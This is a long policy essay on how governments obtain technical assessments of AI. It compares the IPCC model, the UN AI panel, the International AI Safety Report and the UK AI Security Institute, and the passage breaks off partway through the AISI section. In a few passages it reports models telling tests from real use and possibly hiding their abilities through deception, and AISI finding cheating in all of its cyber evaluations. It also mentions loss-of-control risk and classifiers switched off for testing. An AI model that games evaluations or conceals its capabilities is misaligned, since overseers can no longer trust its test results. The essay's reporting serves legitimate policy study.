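# Alternatives to an IPCC for AI: how governments can get technical assessments of artificial intelligence

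## What does the IPCC do, and what would governments want from a counterpart for AI?

A technical assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) describes for policymakers what AI systems can do, what harm they might cause and how well the available safeguards work. Governments need these assessments because the companies that build the systems hold much of the best evidence. A common proposal is to copy the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), through which governments have assessed climate science since 1988. An IPCC for AI would be a standing international panel that assesses the published science on AI for all governments. The closest existing body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. Governments can also turn to reports by independent experts, state institutes that test AI models, standards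 bodies, forums such as the OECD and the G7, and laws that require developers to disclose what they know.

Whether those other routes are substitutes for an IPCC for AI or do a different job depends on what the IPCC does, and mostly on its procedure.

### How the IPCC produces a report

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC, a panel whose members are now 195 governments. The governments meet about twice a year, decide by consensus and elect a bureau of experts to lead each round of reports. The Geneva secretariat has only 15 staff, according to Hannah Hughes's *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, a 2025 paper for the designers of a similar body on antimicrobial resistance. Hundreds of scientists write the reports without pay. They assess existing research in three groups, which cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation,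 and mitigation.

Under the IPCC's procedures (IPCC, 2018), a scoping meeting drafts an outline of a proposed report. The panel of member governments then decides whether to commission the report and sets its scope, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the bureau of the relevant working group chooses among them, taking into account the range of scientific views and geography.

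The authors write a first draft, mainly from peer-reviewed literature, though they may use other material if they can justify it. They use a calibrated vocabulary to express confidence, based on how strong the evidence is and how far the literature agrees. They must set out conflicting views when each has serious scientific support.

The draft report then goes through two rounds of review. Outside experts normally have eight weeks to comment on the first draft, and governments and experts have at least eight weeks to comment on the second. Authors answer every comment in writing, and the IPCC later publishes the answers (IPCC, 2024). Governments then send another round of written comments, on the Summary for Policymakers only.

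At the end of the process, governments "approve" that summary but only "accept" the long report underneath, a distinction the IPCC (2024) explains in its factsheet on endorsement. Approval means that government delegates discuss the summary line by line until they agree on it, with authors in the room to check each change against the chapters. Acceptance means that governments affirm the report is comprehensive, objective and balanced without negotiating its sentences, and its cover carries the words "but not approved in detail". Delegates therefore negotiate only a small part of the text, though it is the part meant for ministers. Because they must reach consensus, the summary has to accommodate every strongly held objection, and delegations have used this to reword or remove passages.

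Hughes argues that governments gain from taking part, because officials who comment on drafts build expertise in their ministries and come to feel that they own the result. The first IPCC report, in 1990, became the common basis for negotiating the UN climate convention. A government that has agreed to a sentence in plenary will find it awkward to dispute it in a treaty negotiation a year later.

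The drawback is that IPCC assessments take a long time. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford, estimates that a full cycle takes five to seven years. For the current cycle, the IPCC chose its authors in August 2025. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables still under consideration in October 2026. The earliest would deliver a first volume in April 2028, 32 months after the authors were chosen, and the slowest would deliver the last one in July 2029, after 47 months.

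Governments have not agreed on a timetable for the IPCC's seventh assessment (AR7). Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that the October meeting in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row to end without agreement on one. One camp wants all three volumes out before a UN review of climate action concludes in 2028. Another, whose most vocal members include India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, wants the volumes on impacts and mitigation to come later. Bomzan reports their argument that the faster schedule leaves less than three years for the work and makes the science fit a political calendar. On 4 December 2026 governments agreed a budget for 2027 and put off the timetable decision to a meeting in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

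The IPCC's funding is also a weak point, because it comes largely from voluntary contributions. Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* reports that the United States has supplied about 30% of these contributions over the panel's history, some $67 million, and paid nothing in 2025. American officials stopped attending plenaries in March 2025. President Trump then ordered a withdrawal in a memorandum of 7 January 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The IPCC has no formal exit procedure, so in practice a government leaves by staying away. The panel carries on without the United States, but the episode matters for anyone who wants to copy the design, because a government can slow an assessment or deprive it of funds without changing the text.

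### Two other UN models

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), founded in 2012, is the body most similar to the IPCC. At both, governments help to set the scope of each assessment and approve the summary. Pouget and colleagues describe approval at IPBES as typically less detailed than at the IPCC, but IPBES's guide for its experts prescribes the same line-by-line process. A clearer difference is that IPBES assessments use "grey literature", such as government and non-profit reports, and Indigenous and local knowledge as well as peer-reviewed papers. The International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED, 2026) criticises the IPCC because, it says, knowledge that isn't published in a journal cannot get into the report, even when the authors recognise its importance. Using more kinds of evidence makes an assessment harder to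 write, since authors have to reconcile different standards of proof. The precedent is still useful for AI because so much of the relevant work appears outside journals.

The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) gives governments a smaller role than the IPCC does. The General Assembly created it in 1955, and 31 member states nominate its experts. Governments supply data and comment on drafts, but they do not approve the reports. UNSCEAR is funded from the regular UN budget, so it does not depend on donors as the IPCC does. The American memorandum of January 2026 lists the IPCC and IPBES but not UNSCEAR. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, attribute the committee's long authority to its narrow role. It evaluates radiation risks, and bodies such as the International Atomic Energy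 Agency turn the findings into standards. Pouget and colleagues doubt that this would transfer to AI, because radiation science is fairly stable, the committee avoids economic questions, and only 31 countries sit on it. Those are good reasons to expect a similar AI committee to face more difficulty, but weaker reasons to think that line-by-line approval would reduce it.

### Where the idea of an IPCC for AI came from

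In December 2018 the governments of Canada and France announced plans for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, modelled on the IPCC. The result, in 2020, was the Global Partnership on AI, a smaller group that ran research projects.

The idea came back after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In a 2023 article in *Nature*, Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues called for an IPCC-like body on digital technology. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called for a similar body on AI that September. A month later, a group that included Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, proposed an International Panel on AI Safety.

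The most careful version from that year is the "Commission on Frontier AI", the first of four possible institutions described in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). Several of the paper's eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and another, Yoshua Bengio, went on to chair the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), which the British government commissioned that November. The proposed commission would convene experts to assess subjects such as the dangerous uses of advanced systems, the distribution of benefits and the effect of regulation on innovation. Ho and colleagues argue that experts disagree widely about what advanced AI will bring, and that some of the dangers may call for international action before they materialise. In their view, governments will struggle to prepare together without a shared understanding of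 where the technology is heading, which a representative group of experts could provide.

Ho and colleagues' paper is one of the founding texts of the idea, but it also makes a case for alternatives by raising two problems with its own proposal. The first is scientific, because research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce and future capabilities are hard to predict. They suggest that the commission could stimulate research through workshops and published agendas, and could write a shared conceptual framework first, as IPBES did. The second problem is political. The experts would need protection from governments that pursue their own interests, and wide national representation, which gives a panel its legitimacy, might make agreement on the science harder to reach. Experts nominated by governments, as the IPCC's are, would have no established discipline comparable to climate science to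 help them resist political pressure. Ho and colleagues consider the aim worthwhile, but they conclude that a commission with broad political representation may fail to build consensus, and that the pace of change may favour "less institutionalized and politically authoritative scientific advisory panels".

### Why AI is the harder case

An IPCC-style cycle takes five to seven years, which is the obvious difficulty in using one for AI. If governments had started a cycle when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the report would arrive between late 2027 and late 2029 and follow an outline written when that chatbot was new. Climate science also moves, but a sea level measurement from 2022 is still valid, whereas a test of an AI model from 2022 describes a product that its developer has long since replaced. Velasco and colleagues conclude that AI needs faster reporting and a mix of expertise that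 traditional panels have not fully developed.

The IPCC works from a huge literature that is mostly open to inspection. Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists from 66 countries wrote one recent IPCC assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers. Pouget and colleagues point out that important AI research, by contrast, often skips peer review because its authors want to publish quickly, while much of the most current information on what the leading systems can do and how people use them is proprietary. Companies have commercial and legal reasons to be selective about what they share. Assessors who rely only on peer-reviewed work will miss this evidence, but if they use the companies' own figures, they have to find another way to check them.

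States also compete directly over AI. National interests affect climate politics too, as the quarrel over the IPCC's calendar shows. But governments treat leadership in AI as a source of economic and military strength, so a finding about a model's capabilities can also provide intelligence about a rival. The choice of subject is contentious as well. Pouget and colleagues observe that a report limited to the dangers of advanced systems would frustrate the many countries that worry more about missing the benefits, while a broader one would take longer and give governments more to argue about.

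### Four things a government may be asking for

The word "assessment" covers at least four different products, which causes some of the confusion about an IPCC for AI. A government might, for example, want to know whether AI models can help criminals break into computer networks.

A government may want a *synthesis*, in which experts collect the existing studies, weigh them and report what is known and how firmly. They do no new testing. The IPCC works this way, and the approach suits slow decisions, such as whether the country needs a new law.

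A minister who must respond to a particular model next month needs an *evaluation*, a direct test of the model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. For example, testers might give the model hacking exercises and record how many it completes, or try to get it to help with requests it is meant to refuse. Testing before the developer releases the model is called pre-deployment testing. The priority is usually frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable at the time.

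Two competent teams can test the same model and get different results because one allowed it more attempts or better tools. To compare those results, a government needs *an agreed way to measure* that specifies which exercises to use, under what conditions, and what counts as success. Someone still has to apply that method to a model to learn anything about it.

The last product is *continuous monitoring*. A test covers only the version tested, but developers update models, users find new purposes for them, and attackers learn. Someone has to keep a running record of incidents, use and capabilities after release.

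Climate policy splits this work among several bodies. The IPCC's working groups synthesize the research. A separate IPCC task force, set up in 1999, writes the methods governments use to count their greenhouse gas emissions. National inventories and observation networks then track emissions and the climate over time. An IPCC for AI would do only the first of these jobs, and it would start with far fewer shared methods and records to draw on.

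### How to compare the alternatives

In 2003, David Cash and colleagues studied how research on environment and development reaches decision-makers. They found that scientific advice is more likely to have influence when its users regard it as credible (the evidence and arguments are technically sound), salient (it bears on the decision at hand) and legitimate (the process was fair and took account of differing interests and values). Four narrower tests make it possible to check each source of advice on AI for these qualities.

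*Currency* is how recent the evidence is when a government reads it. A report published last week can still be out of date if it rests on experiments from two years ago. Currency matters mainly for salience, but in a field that changes as fast as AI, old evidence also stops being credible.

*Neutrality* means that governments, companies and funders do not steer the findings. It affects both credibility and legitimacy. These groups can steer the findings by changing the text, as when a delegation strikes out a sentence, or much earlier, by choosing the questions and authors or setting the budget.

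*Access* is what the assessor may see or use. The lowest level is the public interface that any customer has. The highest includes the developer's internal records and the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. The IPCC seldom has to bargain for access, but in AI the level of access often determines whether a finding is credible.

*International reach* means how many governments, and which ones, take part in an assessment and accept its results. Pouget and colleagues say the absolute minimum is the countries most involved in developing and deploying advanced AI, so a body missing either the United States or China falls short no matter how many others join.

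Cash and colleagues also found that trying to improve one of the three qualities usually weakens the others somewhat, and the IPCC fits this pattern. Repeated rounds of government involvement give it a reach that few scientific bodies can match, but they are also a large part of why readers wait so long for its reports.

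## What do the UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report already provide?

Two groups of experts already write international syntheses of the research on AI. The Safety Report has appeared in two full editions since January 2025, and the UN Panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. Governments set up both, but they do not approve the text line by line as they do with IPCC summaries, so the experts decide the final wording. This makes annual publication possible, but it also means that no government has endorsed the findings and ministers are free to ignore conclusions they dislike.

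### The Safety Report

The countries that attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, mandated the Safety Report in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has chaired it from the start. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a representative to an Expert Advisory Panel, but the experts, led by Bengio, collectively had "full discretion" over the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The government nominees can therefore comment on a draft but, unlike delegates at an IPCC plenary, cannot hold it up until a sentence changes.

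This arrangement is fast, but it relies heavily on the chair. Bengio has warned publicly since 2023 that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, so a sceptical government has reason to suspect bias. The writing group is broad and describes disagreements among researchers instead of settling them, which offers some protection. Participation is a more serious weakness. China nominated a representative for both editions, but the United States, whose companies build most of the leading models, nominated one only for the first.

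The International AI Safety Report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT, that can perform many kinds of task. It assesses what these systems can do, what risks they carry and how well the available methods reduce those risks. It groups the risks into three kinds: malicious use, such as fraud or cyberattacks; malfunctions, which range from false answers to systems that escape their operators' control; and systemic risks from wide adoption, such as job losses.

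The first edition of the International AI Safety Report found good evidence for harms such as scams and fake sexual images. It reported that experts disagreed about loss of control, which some thought implausible and others thought likely. It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may impose measures that turn out to be useless, while one that waits for proof may act too late.

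The first edition also showed how quickly a yearly synthesis goes out of date. The writers finished on 5 December 2024. Before publication the following month, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were so much better than earlier results that Bengio added a note about them. The team then began publishing shorter Key Updates between editions. The October 2025 update covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the November 2025 update covered technical safeguards and how companies manage risk.

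The second edition of the International AI Safety Report described large gains in mathematics, programming and autonomous work, although AI systems still failed at some simple tasks. Several developers added safeguards to new models during 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Models had also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes reassuring test results harder to trust. The report found no clear effect on total employment but some signs of weaker demand for junior workers in occupations exposed to AI. Twelve companies had published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, but most of these commitments remained voluntary.

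The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, ran the secretariat for the second edition together with Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. No treaty or UN resolution guarantees further editions. The series depends on governments continuing to want it and someone paying for the staff, so its future is less secure than the UN Panel's.

### The dispute over ties to governments

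The UN Panel began with the Global Digital Compact, adopted in September 2024, in which UN member states promised to create a scientific panel on AI. Costa Rica and Spain led the later negotiations over the panel's design. Much of the argument that followed was about how close governments should be to the experts.

The first draft resolution, from March 2025, proposed a two-tier Panel. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, the UN Secretary-General would have appointed a 20-member Expert Committee to oversee the Panel's outputs, and the General Assembly would have elected a 40-member Advisory Committee. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group at Oxford, proposed letting an advisory council review the annual report to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy.

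Governments then considered a body closer to the IPCC's plenary. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes a "Plenary on AI" that would have met twice a year to discuss and give input on the Panel's work. The plenary would also have elected a ten-member committee to help choose the experts.

By June the negotiators' draft had moved to a single list of 40 experts. Global Partners Digital (2025), a digital-rights organisation, called that draft "a clear regression" because it gave states more control over appointments and outside groups a smaller role. Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue But Questions Linger* reports that Iran wanted selection to stay firmly under member states' authority, and that civil society, academia and industry got only two sessions of a couple of hours each in eight months of talks.

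Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries and later joined the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the split in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He writes that the bloc wanted more say in nominating experts and a light link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration and governance. Richer countries, he says, opposed any channel that might let governments influence the Panel's work. Everyone agreed much more readily that the Panel needed protection from large technology companies.

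Both sides had a reasonable case. Governments tend to trust a body that responds to their priorities, and Oweke argues that experts who work in complete isolation may produce findings that policymakers cannot use. But guidance over a panel's administration can become a way to steer its findings. The developing countries' proposal was much weaker than what governments already have at the IPCC, because it did not ask for the power to approve the text. The final resolution contains neither the plenary nor the advisory tier. Governments kept a role in appointments, and they can question the Panel's co-chairs in the General Assembly up to twice a year.

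### The mandate

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution gives the Panel the job of "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Panel has no mandate to test models and no power to demand information from companies.

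The Panel must produce one summary report a year, which should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Its members may add thematic briefs on subjects of their choice. The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups, where the members present the annual report. The Assembly excluded military AI from the scope of both the Panel and the Dialogue.

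The UN Panel's findings do not need approval from any government or UN office. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel states that they are "not subject to UN review or approval" and that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

The UN Panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General had to run an open call and recommend a full list to the Assembly, considering expertise, geography, gender and nominations from member states. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are ineligible. Candidates must disclose their conflicts of interest. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied in the autumn of 2025, so the Secretary-General's office had far more candidates to choose from than an IPCC bureau that relies on nominations. It also had more discretion, since the Assembly received only one name for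 each seat.

### The vote and the American objection

The Secretary-General's list went to the Assembly in February 2026. It would normally have passed without a vote, but the United States asked for one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that on 12 February, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted with the majority, as did China and Russia.

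The American representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* quotes her as saying that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate".

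This describes the Panel inaccurately, because its members can neither make rules nor recommend them. The objection fits the Global Dialogue better, since governments discuss policy there, although the Dialogue cannot regulate anyone either. The American position had also hardened. Six months earlier, the United States had let the founding resolution pass by consensus, even though it forced a vote that same morning on another text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* shows.

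The Panel has two American and two Chinese members, so it can draw on expertise from both of the leading AI countries, but only China backs it politically. If the Panel publishes a finding that is awkward for American companies, the US government could cite its existing objections to the Panel as a reason to ignore it.

At the same meeting, China asked the Panel to treat help for countries with little AI capacity as a core issue. Britain asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. Ukraine abstained because it objected to the expert Russia nominated.

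### What the Panel found in its first four months

The members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. They had until the start of July to produce something for the first Global Dialogue. They split into seven working groups, met more than 60 times online and once in Madrid for three days, and released the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July.

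Their main warning is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. One line of research suggests that the length of software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months.

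The members explain why such scores are a poor guide to safety. A model may have seen the answers during training. Many tests have become too easy to distinguish good models from better ones. Some models can tell when they are being tested, and a model that can also deceive may hide its abilities. Agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision, are even harder to test because their behaviour depends on the tools and on the other agents they meet. The companies design most of the safety tests themselves, and government experts mainly see the results that the companies choose to share.

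The Panel also describes a very concentrated industry. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies produced 91% of these models. The United States had about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. According to UN trade researchers, 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance.

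Much of the rest concerns people whom the industry serves badly. AI works well in only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 developing countries have had their images manipulated into sexual deepfakes.

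The members are more positive about systems built for one purpose and fitted into an institution that already works. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease, and it prevented blindness because a care network treated the patients it found. A trial with nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Türkiye had more mixed results. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice but worse in a later assessment. A version that gave hints and guided pupils through the steps raised practice scores by 127% and avoided most of the harm to later scores.

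### How the Panel handled evidence and disagreement

The UN Panel does not yet have standard terms for levels of confidence, as the IPCC does. Its members state that the text reflects a "broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point, but readers can't tell which points some members doubted.

Ressa acknowledged how this affects the text at a General Assembly briefing on 19 June, recorded in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Forty people who must agree "build toward the center", she said, and governments should read the result as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The remark is useful, but governments still have to guess how much greater the members' concern is. A government would want to know how many members, if any, consider a risk much more or much less serious than the text suggests, and why.

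The Panel is better at identifying gaps in the research. Its members list seven areas where they cannot yet draw confident conclusions. For example, they do not know whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to faster growth across the economy, or how much AI increases the risk that a private group could start a pandemic. They also found little evidence on whether existing rules and voluntary codes for AI are effective.

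The members compare two conflicting results on jobs. American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI have seen a relative fall in employment of roughly 15%, whereas Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The members take the contrast as evidence that institutions shape AI's effects. That is plausible, although the two studies also differ in method and in the workers they cover. A synthesis is still useful for this kind of comparison, because a minister who had seen only one of the studies would think the question more settled than it is.

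The Panel's sources vary in quality. It cites nearly 400 works, including peer-reviewed papers, preprints, company documents and news stories, and does not grade them. Its statement that AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code comes from a blog post by the head of Google, and its 93% accuracy figure for a healthcare assistant comes from a trade magazine item.

The report also shows signs of haste. The summary puts the share of jobs in 2018 that were new since 1945 at over 60%, without naming a country, while the chapter on the economy puts it at roughly 60%, for the United States, since 1940. The members also describe a rise in monthly security fixes for the Firefox browser, from between 20 and 30 to 423, as a 1,000% surge, when the increase was at least 1,300%. These slips do not affect the main conclusions, but two rounds of formal outside review, as at the IPCC,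 would probably have caught them. The members' account of the process mentions no such review.

### Rules still to be written

Some of these problems come from the resolution itself. At the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of governments decides how experts prepare reports, handle conflicts of interest and reach decisions. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on similar rules for the UN Panel, so they adopted a vague text. The co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to work out the procedures and then apply them.

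By June the Panel had established working practices. Bengio told the Assembly that members chose their own working groups and could read every other group's drafts and attend its meetings. An editorial group with at least one volunteer from each working group made urgent decisions about the text, and any member could join in. This openness makes it harder for a small faction to control a chapter, but it doesn't show outsiders how the Panel selects studies or handles members' differing interpretations of the same evidence.

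At the same briefing, the European Union asked the co-chairs how they settle real scientific disagreements and how these would appear in the text, how they manage conflicts of interest, and how they keep informal consultations with outside experts free of bias. Bengio had said only that the Panel might set up a way to consult people outside it.

The thematic briefs make the need for rules more pressing. The members want to use the briefs for urgent subjects between annual reports, and have mentioned child safety, the environment and the effectiveness of AI governance. The EU has asked for briefs on cybersecurity and the labour market, among other topics. A brief could reach governments within weeks, but Oweke notes that it goes through less scientific scrutiny than an annual report. Without a published procedure, governments will not know how much scrutiny a brief has received.

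The Panel has until spring 2027 to settle this. Its next annual report, which the UN describes as the first comprehensive one, is due for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. Later that year, the General Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact and may decide whether the Panel continues, and on what terms. Governments that lost the argument over a plenary could then reopen it.

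### Do the two duplicate each other?

The UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report overlap. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel. Both issued reports in 2026 that synthesise published research and warn that safety methods lag behind capabilities. The Panel's report cites the 2026 Safety Report at least seven times, including for the evidence dilemma, which is one of the Panel's central messages, and for the point that safety assurance depends largely on developers' goodwill.

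When the two reports agree on frontier AI safety, a government learns little beyond what the Safety Report had already established, because one report is partly a source for the other and the same person helped to lead both.

The UN's answer to the charge is not very convincing. In its FAQ, the UN contrasts the Panel's continuing work with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives", but the Safety Report had produced an interim version, two full editions and two updates before the Panel published anything. The Panel's advantage is its firmer legal basis, but that also comes up for review in 2027.

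Differences in scope provide a better defence. Only part of the UN Panel's work covers the same ground as the Safety Report. Much of the rest concerns languages, farming, schools, children's rights and countries that import all their AI. The second edition of the Safety Report dropped the first edition's separate sections on privacy, copyright, the environment and market concentration to concentrate on emerging risks at the frontier. It covers loss of control and technical safeguards at length, while the UN Panel gives them a few paragraphs. This division of labour is close to the one Pouget and colleagues proposed in 2024.

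They also reach different readers. The Safety Report grew out of a series of summits, and about 30 governments take part in it. The UN Panel answers questions from the whole General Assembly, and the Caribbean states, the Arab Group and the EU all spoke at the June briefing. A government with no AI specialists may find a report that deals with mobile-money scams in East Africa more useful than a longer account of how models behave in laboratory tests. An official in London or Tokyo who works on frontier models will learn more from the Safety Report.

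The UN Panel and the Safety Report therefore overlap mostly in the chapters on capabilities and safety. The Panel could refer readers to the Safety Report for those topics and spend its time on others. Cutting either one would lose something the other does not provide.

### The limits of working from published research

Neither group tests AI models, so their members cannot determine what an unreleased model can do or check a figure that only its developer could have produced.

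The UN Panel's treatment of hacking shows the difficulty. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that Mythos, a model it had withheld from general release, could find serious flaws in widely used software. The Panel's report covered this less than three months later, which is very fast for an international assessment. It describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets of data. It also reports that the newest models reproduced known flaws in 83.1% of tasks in a standard test, up from 66.6% for the previous generation.

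This may be enough for a government deciding whether to spend more on cyberdefence. It is much less useful to an official who needs to know whether the safeguards on such a model would stop a criminal from using it. The Panel's evidence on the flaws came largely from Anthropic and from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which had used the model to look for bugs. Both had first-hand knowledge, but they also chose what to publish. The Panel's mandate gave its members no access to Mythos, so they could not repeat the tests.

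## What can a national testing institute learn that an expert panel cannot?

The UN Panel had to describe Mythos from what Anthropic and Mozilla chose to publish about it, but the British government had its own evidence. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an early version of Mythos attack a simulated company network, and it took over the whole network in three of ten attempts. A panel that only reads published research could not have known this until AISI announced it.

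AISI is one of the oldest and largest national institutes, the state-backed technical bodies that test AI models. Its staff can watch a model work on problems that are new to it, with the developer's filters switched off and sometimes before its public release. But they depend on companies for that access. In July 2026, they also lost control of one of their own tests.

### From one researcher to a national institute

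Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, began leading a UK government taskforce on AI in June 2023. He recalled in a post for the AI Safety Institute (AISI) that the department responsible for technology had one AI researcher at the time. The taskforce started with £100 million, and ministers turned it into AISI at the Bletchley summit that November. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* lists assessing new models before and after release first among the institute's tasks. The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. A year later it had over 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million, which is large for a public research body but a small fraction of what the leading developers spend.

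In February 2025 the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on risks with serious security implications, such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and AI-assisted crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The change was smaller than the new name suggests. The UK government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, already covered both safety and security. The institute's publications list shows that its researchers have since also studied how chatbots flatter their users, whether they misinform voters and how much they raise productivity at work.

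No British law requires companies to hand over their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI relies on developers' goodwill and that this arrangement is under threat. The institute has tried to secure that goodwill through voluntary agreements. It works with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models, expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026.

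Companies have a reason to cooperate because they get free testing by specialists. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute's pre-deployment testing with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. A developer would much rather learn of a weakness privately from AISI than have a criminal exploit it after release.

### How an evaluation works

A national institute starts an evaluation with a harm that worries its government, then chooses which models to test. AISI built its main sets of tests around cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, AI agents that act on their own, the strength of safeguards and effects on society. In its first year, it concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best available, since those would show most about where the technology was heading. A state body can also use what its security services know about criminals and hostile governments, which an international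 panel could hardly ask its members to share.

Staff next turn the harm into tasks with a clear result. For hacking, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* recounts, they began by questioning chatbots and then moved on to "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden data. These exercises test one skill at a time, but a real attacker has to combine many, so AISI built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from a first look around a corporate network to complete control of it.

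An institute can keep its tasks private. That makes it less likely that a model saw the answers during training, which is one of the problems the UN Panel found with public tests.

The testers then try to get the model's best performance, because a failure may only mean that they gave it too little help. As *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains, a success proves that the model has an ability, so test results set a lower limit on what it can do, but not an upper one. AISI gives models software tools, runs each task several times and allows long attempts, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It has found that a higher token limit lets agents solve harder tasks and changes how fast the field appears to advance. For hacking tests, the institute also switches off the developer's cyber classifiers, which normally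 block such work.

A raw score means little to a minister, so AISI compares models with people. Specialists may answer the same questions, or staff may estimate how long an expert would need for the task. Staff estimated that an expert would need 20 hours for The Last Ones, a hacking task. This is weaker evidence than a timed trial with human hackers would be.

Scoring a capture-the-flag exercise is easy, since the model either retrieves the data or doesn't. Longer answers, such as advice on a laboratory procedure, need a human expert or another AI model to grade them. Someone also has to check how the model reached its answer, because a model that takes a shortcut has not shown the skill the task was meant to measure. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

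AISI gives its findings to the developer, which can still strengthen the safeguards if the test takes place before release. AISI can publish the findings afterwards but does not have to. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledged in December 2025 that the institute had until then shared its results mainly within government and with companies.

### What AISI has found

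That month AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which combines two years of results from more than 30 models and is still the latest edition. By late 2025, models completed half of the hacking tasks AISI rates as apprentice level, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The length of the tasks they could complete, measured by the time a human expert would take, was doubling about every eight months. On open-ended questions about biology and chemistry, models first matched PhD-level experts in 2024 and later beat them by up to 60%.

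In one experiment, people without specialist training who used AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those who had only the internet. This is worrying, though a plan is only one step, and much of the difficulty lies in the laboratory work.

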